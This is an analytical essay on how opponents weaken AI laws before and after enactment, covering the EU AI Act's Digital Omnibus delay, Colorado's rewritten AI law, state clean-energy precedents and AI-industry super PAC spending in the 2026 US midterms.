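An AI developer that opposes a law may not have to wait ten years for a better one, because most AI laws don't take full effect right away. Legislators often leave a year or more between passing a law and enforcing it so that companies can prepare and officials can write guidance, and opponents can use that time to change the law. Their chances depend partly on whether the law gains supporters faster than it gains opponents.

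### Two expectations about a new law

Political scientists long expected laws to become harder to repeal with age, because people plan their lives around a program's benefits and politicians then find it dangerous to take them away. Researchers call this policy feedback, and Social Security is a standard example. *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (Patashnik, 2022) argued that this research described an unusually calm period. Conservatives made no effort to repeal Medicare after Congress created it in 1965, but they fought the Affordable Care Act for ten years after it passed in 2010.

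Patashnik defines a policy backlash as widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted policy change. He coded 1,932 New York Times articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash". The yearly count peaked at 171 in 1964 and climbed back to 102 in 2017. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, but by the 2010s many were about health care, trade and immigration. The count is a rough measure, since reporters may have come to use the word more freely.

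Patashnik argues that opponents have a reason to keep fighting after a law passes, partly because the federal government now does more and party control is less certain, so the law's future depends more on who wins the next election. He doesn't claim that opponents usually succeed. Dismantling an existing program is still hard, and some threatening laws provoke no backlash.

Patashnik counts concentrated costs among the features that give opponents a motive to undo a law, much as Olson would have expected, and a frontier safety law imposes such costs. Its beneficiaries may not know who they are, since nobody can tell that a safety plan saved them from an attack that never happened. The most likely defenders with something to lose are the auditors who sell the required audits and the developers that have already paid to comply and want their rivals to pay too.

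### How utilities turned against clean-energy laws

Opponents may fight a law harder after it passes than before. Leah Stokes, a political scientist who studied clean-energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio, attributes this to a "fog of enactment" in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast interview *How Interest Groups Shape U.S. Clean Energy Policy*. When a law is large, technical and new, neither the legislators voting on it nor the companies it affects can tell what it will do. Companies find out as the state applies it, and those that dislike the results organize against it.

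Stokes used Texas as an example of both expectations. In 1999 the state restructured its electricity market, and clean-energy advocates got a renewable power requirement into the same bill. *Spiraling Opposition* (Kuptel 2024), which diagrams Stokes's argument as feedback loops, reports that the restructuring distracted utilities and fossil fuel companies from the provision. Wind capacity grew tenfold over the following years, mostly in poor parts of the state. In 2005, as policy feedback predicts, a Republican state senator from one of those areas sponsored an expansion, and the wind companies that had moved in lobbied for it.

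Solar power fared worse in the same 2005 bill. By then the industry had seen what the first law did for wind. Gas plants earned most of their profits when demand peaked, typically on sunny days, when solar panels would compete with them. According to Stokes, an industry lobbyist made sure the bill used "goal" in one place and "target" in another. He later told the state's regulators that a "goal" was binding and a "target" was voluntary. Republican legislators who had voted for the bill wrote to say they had meant the solar requirement to be binding, but the state never put it into effect.

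The utility Arizona Public Service spent more than $50 million on a series of elections, partly to choose the officials who regulate it. In Ohio, utilities that had borrowed to upgrade old coal plants won a subsidy for some of those plants in 2019. Stokes (2021), in *Short Circuiting Policy Book Talk*, estimated that the subsidy could cost about $5 billion. She also listed lawsuits, astroturfing and resistance during implementation among utilities' tactics.

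Kansas is the clearest case of a law's beneficiaries failing to protect it. The Koch-founded group Americans for Prosperity pushed for increasingly hostile bills against wind power. As Kuptel summarizes it, the wind companies had supported the state's renewable energy requirement a few years earlier, but decided that the constant threat of hostile bills was worse than losing the requirement. They negotiated with the group and sought the repeal themselves.

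These four states don't show how often laws fail. By Kuptel's figures, ten states weakened or repealed a renewable requirement and twelve never had any clean-power goal, so at least a quarter of the states with a requirement retreated from it, but most did not. The Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, a mostly admiring review of Stokes's book, objected that utilities were not always the opponents, since some backed clean-energy standards that rewarded their nuclear plants. Utilities also had a reasonable argument against paying owners of rooftop solar panels the full retail price for their power, because poorer customers bore some of the cost.

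The largest AI developers don't seem to have been very uncertain about what SB 1047 would do. They read it closely and fought it before it passed. Stokes's argument fits ordinary companies better, such as a manufacturer or bank that uses AI and discovers late that an AI law covers it.

### The contest over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or keep machinery safe. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. In November 2023, with the talks nearly over, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties, with no penalties at first. Two start-ups that trained such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules.

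The three governments mostly lost. Under the agreement reached that December, all developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. But the negotiators left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which opponents could then contest.

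Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from developers, academics and advocacy groups. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that the code was due in May 2025 but ran late because of disputes over its contents. The Commission published it on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

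Signing the code gave companies a reason to defend it. Within weeks, OpenAI was asking California to accept the code in place of the state's own rules. OpenAI wanted credit for compliance costs it had already accepted, which gave it a small stake in the European law's survival, though it was not campaigning for stricter regulation.

Meanwhile, other companies and some governments were trying to delay the Act. Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of EU ministers in June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years. In early July, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year delay of the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) listed Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML among their companies.

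Executives from Airbus, Siemens and other European companies had signed an open letter against a draft of the Act in June 2023, so many of the companies named already knew what they disliked. The clearing of Stokes's fog may still explain some of the later opposition, since most of these companies don't develop frontier models and may not have seen at first how the Act would affect them. By 2025 the start dates were close, and the promised guidance and technical standards still weren't ready. This gave opponents a stronger argument for delay than they'd had two years earlier, and the Act's supporters had trouble answering it.

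### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

On July 4, 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock". The rules for general-purpose models did start on schedule that August, but on November 19 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the provisional deal between the Parliament and the member states to May 7, 2026, and the final vote to June 29. The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

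| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
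| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | Not in the Act | December 2, 2026 |

The executives had asked for a 24-month delay on everything. They got 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 for products and none for general-purpose models. During the final negotiations, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, also asked lawmakers to pause the whole Act until at least August 2028 and to include general-purpose models, but they did neither.

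The delay also exempts some systems permanently, because the high-risk duties apply to a product already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that begins selling a hiring tool to private employers in the autumn of 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. This supports the argument in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* that delay is "not a neutral administrative step".

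Lawmakers gave different reasons in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They said that the bodies writing technical standards were behind schedule, as were countries that had to set up national authorities. Without those standards and authorities, companies would have had to meet requirements with little guidance on how to show compliance. The amendment also made lasting changes that had less to do with these delays. It weakened a duty to train staff in the use of AI and moved most rules for AI in machinery out of the Act and into separate machinery law.

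Critics think the companies influenced the result. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposals with technology companies' earlier requests. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) traced eight changes, including some to privacy laws, and found that seven were close to what the industry wanted. A match doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, because officials might have thought of a delay themselves when the standards weren't ready. Proof would require something like an internal Commission document that attributes the change to a company's request, or evidence that companies had slowed down the standards.

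Smaller companies also wanted changes. The German AI Association (2026) called the Omnibus a "necessary corrective" to burdens on start-ups. But the Commission originally planned to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of supporting standards and guidance, and the association objected because companies couldn't plan around an unknown date. The final law uses fixed dates, which supporters of the Act also had reason to prefer, since the standards were already late and could easily slip again.

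For frontier developers, the Omnibus changed little and in some respects made the Act stricter. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and let it inspect a company's offices when supervising those products.

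These powers could still be weaker in practice. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal talks with developers. These may fix problems faster than a formal case would, but they also give companies another chance to argue for a narrow reading of the law, and outsiders can't easily tell how much officials concede.

The general-purpose rules may have survived because they had already started to apply, because the code gave companies a way to comply, because the Commission enforces them itself, or because European governments had less reason to protect the developers, most of which are American. All four were true at once, so the European case can't show which mattered most.

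### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI law fared worse than the European one. It covered discrimination in automated decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, rather than frontier safety, but it shows how an American state can lose most of an AI law before anyone has to obey it.

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about Colorado's AI law when he signed it, and he asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). They failed to agree on changes during the 2025 regular session. In a special session later that year, they agreed only to delay the start to June 2026. A working group of legislators and officials then tried to break the deadlock.

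On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI law. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the new law drops the original law's central requirement, a duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that companies no longer have to assess their systems' effects or run risk-management programs. The new law mainly requires disclosure and documentation, and it gives consumers some rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them.

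Colorado's replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then. LawFuel reported around June 2026 that the court order xAI had obtained against the old law also covered the new one. The order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI doesn't have to make that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

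Supporters of regulation also had a part in replacing Colorado's 2024 AI law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the replacement as the result of several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more regulation and groups worried about its costs. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported broad support from both parties. Still, the opponents negotiated from a strong position, since the governor shared many of their concerns and the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit.

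In Stokes's account, Texas companies learned from several years under a working law. But Colorado's original law never took effect, and the European high-risk duties haven't started, so companies must have learned about the costs while preparing to comply. A compliance department can estimate what an audit will cost long before the first one is due. The people a law protects have no equivalent way to learn. No rejected job applicant in Colorado had used the 2024 law to challenge a decision, so none could tell a legislator what they would lose if it were repealed.

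### Europe without super PACs

Opponents can weaken an enacted law without American-style campaign spending. *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, a comparison of AI lobbying in the United States and Europe by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, describes the American industry's central strategy as influencing politics before the election. Opponents of the EU's AI Act won a delay without that strategy. The EU has nothing like a super PAC, and voters don't directly elect the commissioners who propose its laws.

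Opponents did have money. *The Simplification Trap*, a blog post by the company Cierra, puts the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers every digital subject, and the share spent on the AI Act is unknown.

National governments were probably at least as important. France and Germany wanted to help their own AI start-ups in 2023, and Poland and the Czech Republic asked for the delay in 2025 before the chief executives did. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the change for machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is thin evidence, but the claim is plausible because a chancellor has reason to protect one of Germany's largest export industries even without donations from it.

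Europe is an imperfect test because American politics reached Brussels too. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the Trump administration helped technology companies try to weaken EU digital laws. Some of those companies' executives had given large sums to the president's political groups. If the donations influenced the administration's position, American campaign money may have indirectly affected the AI Act.

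### Which laws are easier to weaken

A distant start date gives opponents more chances to weaken a law. If they have a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each legislative session before the law starts, their chance over three sessions is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Colorado's legislators took up their AI law in three sessions after passing it, and replaced it in the third. In practice, the chance per session probably rises as the start date approaches and companies begin to spend money on compliance.

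Starting quickly also carries a risk. If duties begin before officials have explained how to meet them, opponents can reasonably complain about the confusion, as the European executives did when the code of practice was late. A law is safer when companies can comply without waiting for another document. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, so it could take effect three months after Newsom signed it. The European high-risk rules depended on technical standards and national authorities, and a delay in either gave opponents a new argument.

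Review clauses are less dangerous to a law than expiry dates. A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators agree to renew it, as the US ban on assault weapons did in 2004, but a law under review stays as it is if they can't agree to change it. Legislators can also strengthen a law that is under review. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its list of banned practices under review, and in 2026 legislators added sexual images made without consent to that list.

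Deadlock before a law's start date should also favor the law, because its duties begin unless legislators act. But in both Colorado and Brussels, many supporters of regulation thought an unprepared start would be worse than a delay. Opponents could then bargain for substantive changes to the law in a bill that had to pass quickly. Pressure from the August deadline may explain why the Omnibus included the machinery exemption as well as a fairly technical change of dates.

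An agency with its own staff can defend a law in ways that scattered beneficiaries can't. Its officials know the subject and usually want to keep their powers. In the EU, the Commission also has a near monopoly on proposing legislation, and its proposal predictably left its own powers over general-purpose models intact. The high-risk rules relied mainly on national authorities, many of which didn't yet exist when the Commission proposed delaying those rules.

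Opponents can win over an agency or leave it short of money. Arizona's utility spent heavily to elect its own regulators, and in Texas the solar requirement stalled between the governor and the utility commission. The 1986 law that loosened gun controls kept the federal firearms agency but limited its inspections. In the Omnibus, legislators wrote that the AI Office should have enough permanent expert staff, but made this subject to the EU's ordinary budget process. Opponents who failed to postpone the general-purpose rules could still try to keep the office's budget small, which would attract much less attention than another amendment to the Act.

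New York's RAISE Act will provide some evidence on whether a later start date makes a law easier to weaken. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, more than a year after Governor Hochul signed it, whereas California's law took effect almost immediately. The two laws now impose similar duties on the same few companies. If opponents weaken New York's law but not California's, the longer wait would be one plausible reason, but so would New York's stricter reporting deadline and its new office.

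## Does election spending help the opponents?

Opponents of the EU's AI Act won a delay without paying for election campaigns. In the United States, Leading the Future and its affiliates spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterms and lost nearly every close general-election race they entered. The spending may even have helped the candidates the donors wanted to defeat. Still, the losses don't prove that the money was wasted, because a super PAC can influence legislators it never campaigns against.

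### Fear and publicity

The argument for a large election fund is that legislators fear it. A legislator who might sponsor a safety bill can't know whether a super PAC will spend millions of dollars against them in the next primary, and may decide the bill isn't worth the risk. The super PAC doesn't have to win many races as long as legislators believe it could beat them. The crypto industry got this reputation in 2024, when its super PACs spent about $40 million on the Ohio Senate race and the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) quotes Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, as saying in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

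The opposite argument is that heavy spending attracts attention, which is usually bad for business. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made the general case in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of how European countries and Japan set their rules on corporate takeovers. Most voters never think about takeover rules, so politicians gain little by mastering them. They defer to the managers who know the subject, and often let them help write the rules. Journalists also rely on these managers for expertise. Culpepper found that managers usually got what they wanted under these conditions, which he called quiet politics. Once voters care about an issue, a politician can win votes by opposing business, and the managers' expertise and access count for less.

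Frontier safety was well suited to quiet politics in 2023, when few voters had a view on compute thresholds and the largest developers were negotiating voluntary commitments with the White House. A super PAC can draw public attention to the issue, because reporters write about its donors, rival groups raise money by attacking it, and candidates mention it in their ads. But public attention may also have prompted the spending. If anger about data centers and jobs had already made AI a public issue, the donors may have turned to elections because private lobbying no longer worked as well.

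### How much both sides spent

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from about $70 million to more than $200 million, mostly because the sources counted different things. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, and Gage counted what super PACs spent for or against federal candidates. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported what such groups had raised. Campaign Legal Center counted the industry's gifts, including those to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) used the groups' own announcements.

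| Total | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million (Gage) | Spending on federal races | To November 6 |
| $79 million (White) | Spending on federal races, from a different tracker | To November 3 |
| $107 million (Chenoweth) | Money raised by AI-focused super PACs | To mid-August |
| Over $180 million (Campaign Legal Center) | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors | To late September |
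| Over $200 million (CNBC) | Money the two largest networks said they had raised | To early July |

Much of the gap is money that was raised but not spent. By mid-August the super PACs had spent only $55.5 million of their $107 million on federal races. The spending totals also leave out state races. WYSU (2026) reported, for example, that Leading the Future had helped fund a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

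All five totals combine both sides. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from White's tracker, shows that Leading the Future alone raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million across 50 races. Gage puts the spending at $27.9 million. About $2 million of that gap comes from different counts for a single Senate race in South Carolina, and the groups' post-election reports, due on December 3, should explain more of it.

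In April, Axios reported that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, much more than the $80.8 million on record. The difference could be pledges, or gifts to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $75 million, or 93 percent, of the money on record. If one of these four lost interest, the network would lose a large part of its income.

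### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law. He ran for Congress in the state's 12th district, where the Democratic primary effectively decides who wins. By Citation Needed's count, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, or 22 percent of its spending on federal candidates.

Its main rival, Public First, spent even more to support him. Citation Needed's *Public First* puts the sum at $13.2 million, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts it at about $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this one candidate.

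Bores lost in June. If the donors wanted to frighten other legislators out of sponsoring similar bills, they got the result they needed. But Stan reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters in the 12th district therefore didn't choose an opponent of regulation, and the donors didn't gain an ally in Congress.

Supporters of regulation thought the attack had helped Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the backlash had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also found it telling that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the loss. Asked about it, the super PAC's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Bot Mutiny's *Leading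 the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

Calvin and Bores both have reasons to say this, and one race can't show whether they are right. Without the attack, Bores would have faced $8.2 million less in hostile spending, but he would also have had less publicity, and Public First would probably have spent less on him. Bores lost even though his side spent more, which is evidence against the simple idea that the side with more money wins.

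In the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and crypto industries also "spent big and lost often", according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

### The retreat to safe seats

Leading the Future did most of its spending by July. It had spent $24.7 million by then, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, so it added only about $13 million in the rest of the campaign. After the primaries, however, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had reported that the latest filings suggested the biggest spending might still be ahead. In late October, Sledge found that just 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) described a group that seemed to be fading, though people had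 once called it a "death star" for candidates who opposed AI.

Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". That is probably part of the explanation, but the donors also had reason to stay out because Leading the Future wants allies in both parties. It can oppose one Democrat in a safe district's primary without opposing the Democratic Party. In a close general election, the same money could help decide which party controls Congress, and the losing party might hold that against the group.

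South Carolina's Senate race was the main exception. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. Other counts run from $3.2 million to $5.2 million. One of them, Building the Future, existed to support candidates who favored data centers, and it began advertising only in mid-October. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Andrews's victory speech, in which she promised that local people would make decisions about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies".

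The $4.8 million is a small share, about 6 percent, of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in all. Sledge's figure of 5 percent must have been out of date by election day, unless The Intercept didn't rate South Carolina as contested.

Leading the Future spent less on its other two losses in competitive races. It spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district. In North Carolina's 1st, it spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary, and a pro-regulation group called Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found an ad that attacked Buckhout for having the AI super PAC's support. This is the most direct evidence that visible spending can hurt the candidate it is meant to help. Leicht had warned safety advocates that public campaigns give opponents material to use against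 them, and the same thing happened to the industry's campaign here.

Many of the network's ads didn't mention AI. Texas Tribune (2026) described one that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". The closest it came to AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that another arm of the same network told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". Gober won his primary, but his voters hadn't expressed any opinion on AI rules. Ads like these are an attempt to spend publicly without drawing attention to AI, which works only until a journalist or an opponent names the donors.

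### Why a win rate says little

Super PACs often publicize their candidates' win rates. After the midterms, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto network, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to support candidates who lost.

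The overall win rate of the candidates a network supports depends little on whether its spending helps them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network supports 50 candidates. Forty are in safe seats and have a 98 percent chance of winning whatever the network does. The other ten would each have a 50 percent chance without its help.

| Effect of the money in the ten close races | Expected wins, safe seats | Expected wins, close races | Overall win rate |
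|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of winning to 70% | 39.2 | 7 | 92% |
| None | 39.2 | 5 | 88% |
| Lowers it to 30% | 39.2 | 3 | 84% |

A network that seriously harmed its candidates would still win 84 percent of its races. Great help and great harm differ by only four wins out of fifty, and luck could easily account for two of those. Networks support safe candidates to earn or reward their loyalty, which may be worth the money but has no bearing on whether the network can defeat anyone. White found that safe bets made up 61 percent of races and 18 percent of the dollars for crypto and AI super PACs combined.

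The same caution applies to Leading the Future's losses. If its money had no effect and each of its three competitive races was even, it would have lost all three one time in eight. But all three candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If that cut each candidate's chance to one in four, the network would have lost all three about 42 percent of the time.

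A better test would compare each candidate's result with those of similar candidates who got no AI money. If Graham lost much more ground than other Republican Senate candidates in comparable states, the data center issue, or the money behind her, may have hurt her. If she did about as well as they did, her loss is better explained by how Republicans did overall that year than by AI.

### Public First and its allies

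Public First was set up in response to Leading the Future and copies its structure, with one super PAC for each party. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads the Democratic arm, and former Utah congressman Chris Stewart leads the Republican one. The network also has a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Anthropic is the largest known donor. It gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to greater regulation. After the election, Gage put its total gifts at $40 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Outsiders can't easily check what effect this condition has, because a gift that pays for research or staff frees other money for campaigns. Citation Needed also lists about $3.2 million in direct gifts from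 six Anthropic employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Leading the Future's spending may have helped its rival, Public First Action, raise money. On June 30, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of that sum had arrived in the previous ten days, around the time of Bores's defeat. The organizers credited a growing backlash against super PACs that attacked supporters of regulation. Their explanation matches what the visibility argument predicts, but fundraisers often make such claims, and the nonprofit's donors are mostly unknown.

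The two networks wanted different laws, but party predicted their candidates' results much better than their views on AI did. The table lists the general-election candidates whom Gage names, apart from those in Leading the Future's safe seats:

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
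| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Pete Ricketts won; Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district the networks supported opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. That was the industry's only clear win over its rival in November. Like the losses, it probably had little to do with AI.

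Wiener is the most significant of these winners for frontier safety. He wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now represent San Francisco in the House. Opponents defeated SB 1047, but his career survived both that fight and the industry's spending.

Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, concentrated on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance's funders include tech workers and teachers' unions, and former Democratic campaign staff run Tomorrow Together. Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reported that Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on ads against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Gage credits the two groups with 11 successes in 11 attempts. Both groups targeted Husted, so there were ten targets, nine of them Republicans. Gage rightly warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate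 from that of the Democratic wave.

Guardrails Alliance says it wants "to make AI money politically toxic". That could eventually be a problem for Public First, since much of its money also comes from an AI company. Voters who dislike OpenAI's president paying for ads may object just as much when Anthropic's chief executive does.

### What voters were angry about

Voters most clearly opposed data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) describes moratoriums, outright bans and, in Edgewater, Florida, a ban written into the city's charter. These places don't represent the country, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where residents already object to a project. But in a national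 Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 percent of Americans also opposed building AI data centers in their local area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life.

More candidates are now talking about large technology companies in their ads. Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against those companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads on what it calls tech accountability. From 2020 to 2024, it had found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. The most common themes in the newer ads were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Some warned of AI's dangers, but the group didn't mention safety plans, audits or incident reports in its summary.

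Commentators disagree about how much any of this affected the result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the question combined two subjects and people can call an issue a major factor even if they would have voted the same way without it.

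Measured support for frontier safety rules depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. In the poll of Californians whose wording both sides had agreed on, 62 percent favored SB 1047. Pollsters working for CalChamber told people that the bill would create a new state agency, expose developers to large fines and perhaps drive companies out of California. Only 28 percent then supported it, and 46 percent opposed it. The samples differed, so the wording may not explain the whole 34-point gap in support, but it probably explains most of it, because people who have never heard of a bill can react only to the description they get.

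Poll questions that mention a tradeoff are more informative. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. However, the phrase "data security" may have made people think of stolen passwords instead of biological weapons.

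Most voters seem to favor safety rules when asked, but they vote or protest because of a data center near their home, a higher electricity bill or the fear of losing a job. A legislator can satisfy them on data centers without requiring anything of frontier developers. Leicht predicted that a mass movement would drift toward such causes. Voters' anger could still help supporters of safety rules indirectly, by making legislators less willing to be seen doing the industry a favor.

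### Looking for legislators who backed down

If the super PAC's money works by scaring legislators, its effects should appear in legislatures rather than in election results. The best evidence would be a sponsor who withdrew a safety bill and said, or wrote privately, that the super PAC was the reason. No such case has become public. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because legislators who back down out of fear have good reason to give another explanation, and bills that are never introduced leave no record.

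The closest case is Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House pressed to drop his AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he stayed publicly defiant for months and still won election to the state Senate. But the pressure came from the president's staff, whom a Utah Republican might well fear more than a super PAC.

Other events in 2026 make it unlikely that election spending strongly deterred legislators. Leading the Future had named Illinois as one of its first four states, and AI and crypto donors spent heavily there in March. Two months later, the Illinois legislature passed its frontier law anyway, including the outside audits. In July, a month after Bores lost, six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has strict federal duties, though they may have felt fairly safe because the bill would also override state laws.

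Deterrence could also be milder, with legislators still sponsoring bills but leaving out the provisions most likely to provoke a campaign. Researchers could test for this by comparing sponsors of earlier frontier bills who must run again in 2028 with sponsors who are retiring. Fear of the donors is a plausible explanation if only those facing another election weaken or abandon their bills, but if both groups do so equally, the cause is probably something else.

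The threat also depends on how many people the donors can afford to attack. Stan reports that Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores. If there were a hundred sponsors across the country, each would have about a 2 percent chance of being a target. That might still worry someone in a close primary, but it should worry legislators less than it did a year ago, since they have now seen the network lose. White makes a similar argument about crypto, whose super PACs spent $64 million in 2026 but failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

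### Plans for 2028

In a statement to Politico quoted by Gage, Leading the Future said that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort and 2028 will show who actually cares". Its unspent money makes this credible for now, but its donors may be less patient. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman isn't one of the network's main donors, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is.

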